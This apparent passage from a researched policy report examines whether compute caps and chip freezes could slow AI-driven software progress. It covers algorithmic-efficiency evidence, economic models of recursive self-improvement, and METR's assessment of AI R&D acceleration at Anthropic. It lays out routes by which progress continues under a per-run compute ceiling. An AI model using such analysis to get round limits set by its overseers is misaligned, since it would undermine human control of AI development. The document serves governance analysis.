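That total understates the compute needed for discovery, because Barnett could count only published experiments. It leaves out failed ideas, early exploration, and most of the later work that confirmed each technique in larger models. If every success had needed 50 attempts of the same size, in line with Shazeer's odds, the total would be about 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which all 10,000 chips in the invented example could perform in nine months. Most failed attempts would be smaller, since researchers drop weak ideas after a small test, although confirming a success can take more compute.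 The researchers also had plenty of compute and little reason to save it. Barnett expects that under a cap they would test ideas on smaller models and stop unpromising runs sooner.

The hardware result is weaker than the FLOP result because Barnett found no hardware figure for 13 of the 36 techniques, including nine of the eleven that took the most FLOP. If all 13 needed more than 8 H100s, the hardware cap would have blocked nearly two-thirds of the techniques.

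The low figures also come mostly from older work. Excluding techniques that took negligible FLOP, the compute used to develop a new technique grew about 2.5-fold a year. Eight of the 36 techniques date from 2024, and a cap of 10^21 FLOP would have blocked all eight. If the trend continues, the median technique in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP on about 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks caps at that level could slow progress. Part of the growth may reflect researchers having more chips to use, rather than new techniques requiring more compute.

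### Gains that appear only at scale

Small experiments are little use if they lead researchers to the wrong ideas. Gundlach and colleagues tested whether they do, using language models of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. They compared a modern transformer with one that lacks most refinements made since 2017, and with an LSTM, which reads text one piece at a time and was the leading design before the transformer. They measured how much compute each design needed to reach a given level of error.

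The refinements made since 2017 reduced the compute needed by about the same factor at every size tested, and most reduced it by less than a factor of two. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the larger models of 2017 gives a factor of about 77, and at 2023 sizes, switching from LSTMs to an early style of transformer reduced compute by a factor of 352.

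The other gain that grew with scale came from correcting a rule for how to split compute between a bigger model and more training text. OpenAI researchers published the rule in 2020, and it favoured bigger models. In 2022 a DeepMind team showed, in its work on a model called Chinchilla, that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. Later researchers traced the 2020 mistake partly to the small models used in the original tests. The two rules work almost equally well at those sizes, and their results differ clearly only in larger runs.

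On a logarithmic scale, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 per cent of the progress they could account for up to 2023 to these two changes. They estimate that the compute needed for a given result fell 3,360-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold fall that Ho and colleagues found for the same years. At 10^16 FLOP, near the bottom of their range, the total gain could be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain they credit to ten years of faster chips. They conclude that limits on compute could slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as their use.

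The largest of these numbers are extrapolations. Gundlach and colleagues measured tiny models and extended the curves to about 10^22 FLOP, so a small error in the slope would change the result greatly. They also point out that nobody has tuned large LSTMs nearly as much as transformers, and better tuning might narrow the gap.

This seems to contradict Barnett because the two papers mean different things by a small experiment. Gundlach and colleagues see little progress at 10^16 FLOP, while half of Barnett's techniques took less than 10^21 FLOP, a threshold 100,000 times higher. An earlier estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite put the transformer's advantage at 20- to 50-fold at only 10^19 FLOP, so a team running experiments of 10^21 FLOP would very likely have noticed it. The Chinchilla experiments took about 10^23 FLOP, which exceeds Barnett's stricter cap but is only a tenth of what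 the MIRI draft permits for a single run.

A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP also limits the damage that misleading small tests can do, because a developer can legally test an idea at the full size of any model it is allowed to train. It would miss ideas that help only in bigger runs, but it could not use them under the agreement anyway. Its compute budget still limits how many full-size tests it can run. The developer in the invented example could run ten a year, and agents that produced ideas faster would not raise that number by themselves.

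### Gains that need no large run

Barnett left out post-training and other ways of improving an existing model. Forethought cites an analysis of techniques such as fine-tuning and better prompting, which found that a single technique often improved results in some domain as much as using five times the training compute would have, and occasionally as much as using about 100 times. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models had the same effect as using ten times the pre-training compute. Reasoning models need extra inference compute, which a developer with a fixed stock of chips has to take from other uses. Developers also use more compute for reinforcement learning than they used to, and Barnett warns that post-training may not always need so little compute.

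Better data can come from small experiments. For the essay *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Dwarkesh Podcast site, September 2026), Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 can perform in about three hours, newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were largely independent, so a developer could find one without the other.

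Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, noted that much of this progress looks achievable by automated researchers who try changes to the data and measure the results. Agents are already useful for that step of the research cycle. But careful filtering may help small models more than large ones, which have the capacity to learn from poorer text as well. The supply of text to filter is also limited, since most of the collections in the study are selections from the same archive of web pages. Synthetic data might extend the supply, but Patel and Han did not test how well it works. Producing it takes inference compute, which a developer with a fixed stock of chips would have to divert from another use.

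More efficient inference frees chips without any change to the main model. Dean gave the example of a drafter, a small model that guesses the next four pieces of text for a large model to check together. If the first three guesses match what the large model would have written, it has produced them in one step instead of three. Forethought cites an informal estimate that the cost of running a language model of a given ability has halved every 3.6 months since late 2021, though part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. As in the worked example, efficiency gains like these reduce the chips needed both to run agents and to serve customers.

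Improving an agent's scaffolding may need no training. A developer can change how the agent splits up a task or keeps its notes, run it on a set of research tasks with and without the change, and keep the better version. This uses compute only for inference, and every copy of the agent can use the improvement as soon as it passes the test.

### Faster training code

Anthropic tests each model it releases by giving it code that trains a small AI system and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again, always on the same chips, so all of the gain comes from using them better. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four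 to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

Anthropic warns that the factor of 52 is not a real-world training speed-up, because it depends on how inefficient the starting code was. It considers comparisons between models, and between models and people, more informative. The test is Anthropic's own, and Anthropic sells the models it tested. A computer can also check the task's result, and as Salvaggio pointed out, recent models have gained most on tasks of that kind.

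Developers have already worked hard on the code for their largest training runs, so there is less left to gain. Denain and Wu assume that pre-training uses 15 to 35 per cent of a chip's top speed. If that is right, even perfect code could train the same model only about three to seven times faster, unless it also reduced the number of calculations. A threefold gain would still have the same effect as tripling the number of training chips, but a developer can get it only once, because no code can run faster than the chips allow.

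## Whether the loop speeds up or dies out

Better software speeds up later research, but the easiest improvements tend to come first, so each further one takes more work. Economists weigh these two effects against each other using a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how new ideas drive economic growth.

### The basic model

In the model, A is the level of software and R is the research input, meaning the amount of research under way at a given moment. A doubles when the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or when the AI researchers improve by enough to have the same effect on progress. Software then grows at this rate:

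growth rate of A = a × R^λ × A^(−β)

The constant a only sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much a larger research effort immediately raises the pace. It is usually below 1, because researchers who work in parallel duplicate work or wait for one another's results. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of software halves the pace a given research effort can achieve.

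While people do the research, R grows only when companies hire. Once AI systems do all of it on a fixed stock of chips, R is proportional to A, because software that is twice as good amounts to twice as many researchers. Putting A in place of R gives:

growth rate of A ∝ A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

Analysts usually compare λ and β as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. As software improves, growth speeds up if r is above 1, slows down if r is below 1, and continues at a constant exponential rate if r is exactly 1.

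Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the work. In a field where software and research input both grow at steady rates, the growing input must exactly offset the growing difficulty, so r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research input. This ratio is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input.

Forethought illustrates both cases with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. Each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the last in the fading case and one and a half times as many in the accelerating case.

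| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed (fading) | Months (fading) | Papers needed (accelerating) | Months (accelerating) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

These cases correspond to an r of about 0.6 and about 1.7. In the accelerating case, infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total, so in theory software would become infinitely good by then. In reality, there is a limit to what any program can get out of a chip. As software approaches that limit, r has to fall to zero, and the acceleration ends when r drops below 1.

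Progress can still be fast when r is below 1. In one Forethought scenario, r is 0.7 and the first software doubling after full automation takes a month. Each doubling then takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but the first five fit into 300 days and make software about 30 times better. Forethought roughly estimates that software and hardware combined now increase AI capacity about this fast. A country that stopped adding chips on the day of full automation could therefore see another year of progress at today's pace before the loop faded.

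### Estimates of r

Most of the estimates in this debate go back to a 2024 study by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI. They compared the growth of software efficiency in several fields with the growth in research effort, using the number of researchers to stand for effort. Forethought lists their central estimates:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| SAT solvers | 3.5 |
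| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using data) | 1.6 |
| Image recognition (training efficiency) | 1.4 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

Forethought considers the image recognition estimate the most relevant of these to frontier AI. Its 5th-to-95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4, so even this estimate leaves open whether progress would accelerate or fade.

The weakest part of the data is the count of researchers. It treats a first-year student the same as the inventor of a major technique, and average quality may have changed as the fields grew. A count of language researchers also leaves out people in other fields whose work improved language models. For example, residual connections, which make very deep networks easier to train, came from image recognition and are now a standard part of the transformer. If that outside effort grew more slowly than the field's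 own headcount, total effort grew more slowly than the count, and the true r is higher.

Leaving out compute has the opposite effect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that staff numbers at leading developers have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's AI computing capacity about 3.3-fold. If some of the gains attributed to extra researchers came from extra experiments, then r for researchers alone is lower than in the table.

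An estimate for algorithms in general shows how rough these measures can be. Sherry and Thompson found that the median family of algorithms improved by 28 per cent a year on very large problems. Forethought divides this by the growth of US programming jobs and computer science degrees, about 7 per cent a year, and gets an r of around 4. Most programmers never try to invent an algorithm, and Forethought warns readers not to put much trust in the result.

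The rate of software progress is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that total research input, including compute, has grown threefold a year, and they list several estimates of how fast training efficiency has improved. If it has improved threefold a year, r is exactly 1. Gundlach and colleagues' estimates of 2.5-fold for frontier-sized models and 1.5-fold for small models give r values of 0.8 and 0.4. Epoch AI's tenfold estimate, which also covers post-training, gives 2.1. Published estimates of software progress alone can therefore put the loop on either side of the threshold.

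Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts from the image-recognition value of 1.4 and adjusts it in five steps:

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training methods add further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware with new methods to discover | 1.7 |
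| Returns get worse before AI can do all the research | 1.2 |

In their report, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden explain how they chose each step, but most of the choices are judgement calls. The first, for example, is a compromise between toy machine-learning experiments, which suggest multiplying by 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. They then let r range from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives a probability of about 60 per cent that progress accelerates at first.

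### What happens if experiments are the bottleneck

The basic model treats research as labour alone and leaves out experiment compute. To combine the two inputs, economists use a formula called a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

R = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is experiment compute and L is cognitive labour, whether people or AI systems supply it. Both equal 1 at the starting point, so R also starts at 1. The weight γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, is the importance of compute relative to labour at that point. The exponent ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution σ (sigma) equals 1/(1 − ρ).

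If ρ is above 0, which means σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If ρ is 0, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas form, K^γ × L^(1−γ), and extra labour always raises output, but less than proportionally. If ρ is below 0, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of one limits how much the other can add to output.

If labour and compute are complements, adding labour alone can speed up research only so much. If γ is 0.5, ρ is −0.2 and compute stays at 1, then as labour grows without limit, the term L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero and R approaches 0.5^(1/−0.2) = 0.5^(−5) = 32. Davidson's essay for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, rounds this to 30. On this formula, even an unlimited supply of vastly superhuman AI researchers could make software progress only about 30 times faster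 than today.

The ceiling is very sensitive to both ρ and compute's weight. With equal weights, it is 1,024 if ρ is −0.1 and 4 if ρ is −0.5. With ρ at −0.2, it is 32 if the weights are equal, about 8 if compute has two-thirds of the weight, and 243 if compute has one-third.

Epoch AI argued from the same formula that if compute and labour are complements, software alone cannot sustain an acceleration. Once labour is abundant, R barely grows, while improvements keep getting harder to find, so the growth rate falls. If λ is 1 and β is 0.25, r is 4, which would be enough for a very rapid explosion if labour were the only input. But with equal weights on compute and labour and ρ at −0.2, growth is fastest when software has improved 243-fold, and even then it is less than twice as fast as when AI labour first matched the human researchers it replaced. Erdil and Matthew Barnett, another sceptic,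 doubt that the acceleration would outlast a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

Davidson thinks the real ceiling is probably higher, for reasons given in two Forethought reports he co-wrote. Abundant labour can make each experiment more valuable because agents can remove bugs before a run starts, choose the most informative tests and stop a run as soon as its result is clear. Agents can also learn from smaller experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Research can move towards prompting, scaffolding and other work that takes little compute.

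The ceiling of 32 also depends on the starting point, and it is right only if labour and compute matter about equally now. For a company with today's chips and one slow researcher, setting labour to 1 and the weights to a half would give the same ceiling, but a full staff of experts on those chips would surely beat that researcher by far more than a factor of 32. The weights therefore can't be equal at every starting point.

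Davidson's most important reason is that software gains also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so each doubling of software can double the supply of both experiments and AI researchers. Both inputs grow in proportion to A, so R does too, whatever the value of ρ. The ceiling disappears, and the outcome again depends only on r. This argument requires experiments of a fixed size to stay useful. If researchers have to test ideas on models close to the frontier, and developers use every efficiency gain to build larger or better-trained models, the number of useful experiments stays the same and the ceiling remains.

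In that case, a per-run cap would not remove the ceiling, because the chips could still run only a fixed number of full-size tests.

### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ, which measures how easily compute can replace labour, from the choices of four AI developers. Their 27 yearly observations cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. If a company can easily replace labour with compute, it will move a large part of its budget to compute when chips get cheaper relative to wages. The size of that shift gives an estimate of σ.

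The first version of their analysis counts research compute in the ordinary way and gives a σ of 2.58, meaning that labour and compute are strong substitutes. The second version counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

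The results differ because compute got cheaper while frontier experiments got more expensive. Between 2014 and 2024 the price of a FLOP fell sharply relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more compute that its share of their spending rose, as happens when compute can replace labor. But their largest models grew even faster than prices fell, so the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose more than wages did. Measured by the cost of these experiments, the companies spent a growing share of their money on the input that was getting more expensive, as they would if labor couldn't replace it.

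For software-only growth to become explosive, the returns have to pass a different test in each case:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive growth on fixed compute |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | r above 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | r times labour's weight (1 − γ) above 1 |
| σ below 1 | β below 0, so that improvements get easier to find |

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible, because human researchers alone would then be enough to set off an explosion.

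The data are too limited to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Under that assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments is the same for every company in every year, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. If a company responded to cheaper chips by expanding research faster than training, the data would not show it, which would push the second estimate towards zero. The headcounts also include sales and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites.

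Whitfill and Wu tried several variations and describe the results as qualitatively similar. That holds for the second version, whose estimates stayed close to zero or below it. The first version's estimate stayed above 1 when they used only DeepMind's data, which have the best wage figures, but it fell to 0.89 when they changed how they calculated the price of compute. That is slightly below 1, the threshold between substitutes and complements, so the more optimistic version is less secure than its headline figure suggests.

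### When compute takes two-thirds of the budget

If σ is close to 1, which is between the two estimates, the outcome depends on the share of the research budget that goes to compute. A company that spends efficiently divides its budget according to what each input contributes, so compute's share of spending is an estimate of γ. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing frontier models. If compute accounts for the other two-thirds, r must be above 3 for the loop to accelerate.

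Dividing the historical estimates by three gives about 0.5 for image recognition and reinforcement learning, 0.4 for linear programming and 0.3 for chess. Only SAT solving stays above 1, at about 1.2. Chips are unlikely to account for close to two-thirds of the cost of SAT research, though. On this calculation, software-only progress in AI would fade.

Forethought makes a much smaller correction for fixed experiment compute, from 4 to 3. It reasons that past compute growth didn't increase the number of near-frontier experiments, because frontier models grew as well, so researchers would lose less than it seems when compute stops growing. It also expects post-training research to need few large experiments. Dividing the 4 by three instead would leave 1.3, and Forethought's next adjustment, for the loss of new hardware scales to explore, would reduce that to about 0.75. So the disagreement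 over compute is large enough to change the result even for someone who accepts all of Forethought's upward adjustments.

The two-thirds figure has problems too. It comes from years when companies expected to keep buying chips. It also measures the value of a little more labour or compute at that time, so it is a less reliable guide to what would happen if labour suddenly grew a thousandfold.

### Forethought's simulation

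Davidson and Houlden used their estimates to simulate AI progress on fixed compute. The simulation begins when AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8.

Davidson and Houlden based that range on several rough methods. Five researchers they cite guessed that overall AI progress would become 2 to 20 times faster, with an average of about 5, which Davidson and Houlden convert to 10 for software. Another method used the economic formula with ρ at 0 and equal weights. Thinking 30 times faster then multiplies the pace by 30^0.5, or about 5.5. Having 30 times as many copies multiplies it by only 30^0.3, or about 2.8, if λ is 0.6, because copies get in one another's way. The two effects together give a 15-fold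 speed-up. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because weaker AI systems may already have made the easiest improvements by then.

If software recently doubled every three months, as the simulation assumes, an eightfold speed-up cuts the doubling time to about 11 days. After this jump, r determines whether progress keeps accelerating, and r falls steadily as software approaches its limits. The simulation also allows for the weak effect of parallel labour, so doubling times change slowly. With its central values, each doubling takes only about 3 per cent less time than the one before. The central case is therefore a sudden jump, then gentle acceleration, and later a slowdown.

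They ran the simulation many times with values drawn from their ranges. The results count progress from software and compute together at recent rates, and assume that software has supplied half of it:

| Progress achieved | Probability within one year | Probability within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

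Three years of progress means roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute with no new chips. Davidson and Houlden don't have much confidence in the exact numbers, but they think the broad result is meaningful: progress over a year could easily be more than 3 times faster than now and might be more than 10 times faster, but 30 times would take a new paradigm. In a version that includes the time needed to train each new generation of models, progress is delayed but the broad result holds, because developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training.

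The simulation fixes σ at 1, so it has no compute ceiling, but this makes little difference to the initial speed-up. With ρ at −0.2, the CES formula gives a speed-up of about 10 for the same 900-fold increase in labour, or 7 to 8 if the extra copies get in one another's way as much as Davidson and Houlden assume. Both figures are close to their median of 8. The models differ mainly in what happens next. With a ceiling, more labour soon stops helping much and progress slows, while in the simulation progress can continue for as long as r stays high.

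Another major uncertainty is how far software can improve. Davidson and Houlden estimate that it could become between a million and 10^16 times more efficient after AI takes over research, though they admit that this involves a lot of guesswork. They start from the estimate that the human brain uses about 10^24 FLOP to learn over a lifetime, the same as the MIRI draft's ceiling for one training run. They assume that the first fully automated AI researcher takes 10^28 FLOP to train. If both figures are right, the ceiling would delay such a system until training became 10,000 times more efficient, but would not in principle rule it out.

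### Whether the loop is already strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues ask a question that bears directly on a chip freeze: whether AI systems are now good enough to accelerate their own progress without any growth in people or compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It occurs when the product of three quantities is above 1:

- the returns to research effort, which is r;
- the extra research effort that comes from a more capable model;
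- the extra capability that comes from more efficient software.

They set r to 1, based on threefold yearly growth in both software and research input. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Judging by past models, each doubling of training efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. With r at 1, the loop sustains itself only if those points double the research effort, a gain of roughly 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

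Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has actually raised productivity by around 9 per cent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported that their productivity had quadrupled, which is about 9 per cent per point when compounded over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be strengthening, since recent steps in capability have helped researchers much more than early ones did.

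The margin depends heavily on r. If software has really been improving tenfold a year, as the highest cited estimate suggests, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent gain. If the staff's fourfold figure were replaced with the 1.4- to 2-fold gains found in a survey of technical workers, the 9 per cent gain would fall to between 2 and 4 per cent, below either threshold. In a research note for METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

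Under their condition, an acceleration can start and then stop. If two processes each account for half of training cost and AI can improve only one of them, even a hundredfold improvement in that process would cut the total by just under half. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare a research agent to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the low ones. A burst of gains from agents would then end when the easy improvements ran out, unless the agents had also become good enough to make harder ones.

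Holding compute fixed might cause such a stall by itself. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has been faster at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues give a formula for the extreme case, in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, freezing compute stops capability from growing however good the algorithms get. But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found mostly large-scale methods because they expected to have more compute each year. Under a freeze, researchers would have a strong reason to look for methods that work at the size they are allowed to train. If such methods exist, past progress makes fixed compute look more restrictive than it would be.

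Freezing chips would also cut a loop that Cunningham and colleagues treat separately, in which better AI brings in more revenue, which buys more chips. That revenue could still buy more and better training data, so this route to faster progress wouldn't close completely.

### The measurement that would decide

The most useful single measurement would be how much faster discoveries come when research labour rises and experiment compute stays the same. The CES formula shows how large the increase in labour has to be for the rival views to give clearly different answers. The table assumes equal weights and gives the pace of research relative to the start:

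| Research labour | Strong substitutes (σ = 2.58) | Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | Mild complements (ρ = −0.2) | Perfect complements (σ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.6 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1 |
| 100 times | 35 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| 1,000 times | 330 | 32 | 10 | 1 |
| Unlimited | No limit | No limit | 32 | 1 |

A test with ten times the labour would show whether researchers are useless without more compute. It would hardly separate Forethought's assumption from a ceiling of 32, because a rise to 3.2 and a rise to 2.8 would look the same in noisy data. Telling them apart would take roughly a hundredfold increase in labour. A company couldn't hire that many people for a test, but it could run that many agents.

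Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute, using AI labour to make this affordable. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But managers can only guess, and a doubling is much too small to reveal a ceiling.

Such an experiment would also have to run long enough to show whether efficiency gains let later experiments use less compute, because the ceiling depends on that. To estimate r, outsiders would need to know how fast the companies are improving training efficiency and how they divide their research budgets among people, experiments and inference. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share that goes to inference for research.

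## What has been measured inside AI companies

METR, an outside group, reviewed Anthropic's internal data, including many of these figures, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before and how much of any speed-up came from using AI to do the research.

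### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR test scores for released and unreleased models, records of how efficient its training methods had become, and the compute it used for training in each area. METR also saw headcounts, the volume of code staff produced, spending on agents' inference over time, staff surveys, and internal documents about agents' autonomous research. It interviewed about 15 key people, within an agreed scope that excluded the most sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive to share.

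METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an Associated Press report published by KSL. AI companies give it free access to their models.

The central measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models against time and found that they have risen 1.9 times as fast since around October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

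The result depends partly on models the public has never used. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic had published lower estimates of at least 1.5 with Opus 5.5 in September and later 1.7 with Haiku 5.5. METR says its figure is higher than 1.7 because it includes the newest unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at the public models could argue for a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate.

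METR judges overall that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. That range is wider than the statistical interval, and team members disagreed with one another. They had thought a large speed-up unlikely because ideas get harder to find and progress depends partly on growing compute. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

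The judgement covers well-specified tasks, meaning ones that a computer or language model can grade. Progress on vaguer work may have been slower, and METR lists this as one reason its figure could be too high. Another is that Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly from 2023 to 2025, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. The figure could also be too low, because some growth rates rose further in recent months and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful the models became.

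### What caused the speed-up

Anthropic's training compute kept growing and kept contributing to progress, but METR is confident that its growth did not speed up enough to explain why the models started to improve faster.

METR tentatively estimates that about 80 per cent of the present acceleration comes from using AI in research. It thinks AI contributed less to the start of the acceleration in late 2025, when other causes probably played a large part. A wave of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have set off the acceleration, but none of these explains why it has lasted. This version of the argument comes from Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, made for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for the software feedback loop. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting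 people, and that agents working alone do not yet make the most important contributions.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist has a simpler explanation, which is that Anthropic may have adopted reasoning models and large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast when the company introduced these methods in 2024, and research agents were too weak at the time to have caused that change. Anthropic's models show no such break in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025. On this view, each company sped up once, and the industry's frontier did not speed up twice.

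OpenAI's case also weakens the argument from persistence. Its faster pace lasted well beyond 2024, so a change of method can raise the rate of progress for a long time without help from research agents. However, METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not, and found that staff and records pointed to AI. Outsiders can't tell how strongly, because Anthropic removed most of that evidence from the published version.

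### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been removed and to state which conclusions depended on it. According to Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA*, the removed material included estimates of how much training had sped up, how progress was divided between compute, data and algorithms, forecasts for future models, and the analysis of several bottlenecks.

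METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. All the evidence together still supported several interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, replied on the day of publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes his full statement. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He writes that Anthropic removed the details because they are commercially sensitive and because explaining exactly what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster, adding to the risks METR worries about. He says that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the research. He also promises a report with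 Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

His second reason is partly sound, because a list of the methods that worked would help a rival. But totals such as the share of chips that run research agents would help a rival much less than a training recipe would, and they are what outsiders most need.

### Anthropic's early-warning threshold

METR also reviewed Anthropic's earlier judgment, in a risk report dated August, that its models had not reached an early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The Associated Press quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

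*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a two-part test in Anthropic's safety policy. The test is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is plausibly the cause, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report. She concludes from the public version that Anthropic has met this test.

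Early in November, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On 10 November it amended the prospectus again to say that it had met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that Anthropic based this determination on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The determination is therefore a forecast and adds no new measurement. In the document that came with its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic said that this model does not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. Both statements can be true because the policy counts expected progress as well as observed progress.

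### How much of the gain came from chips

Research uses compute for more than training. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional and works at OpenAI, points out that Anthropic's agents use inference compute to write software, design experiments, produce training data and analyse results. Every leading company has greatly expanded its inference compute since METR's baseline period. Ball accepts METR's study as good evidence that AI is now an important input to making better AI. He also reports doubts from David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both speaking for themselves. They objected that the public report lacks rigour, partly because of the redactions, and that Anthropic's spending on compute seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

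Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if agents let researchers produce more ideas, it makes sense for a company to buy more compute to test them. The essay uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80 per cent to below half if research compute has grown in proportion to the help from AI.

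The exponents roughly explain why. When labour and compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 per cent of the resulting gain and compute for 45 per cent, and 55 per cent of METR's 80 is 44.

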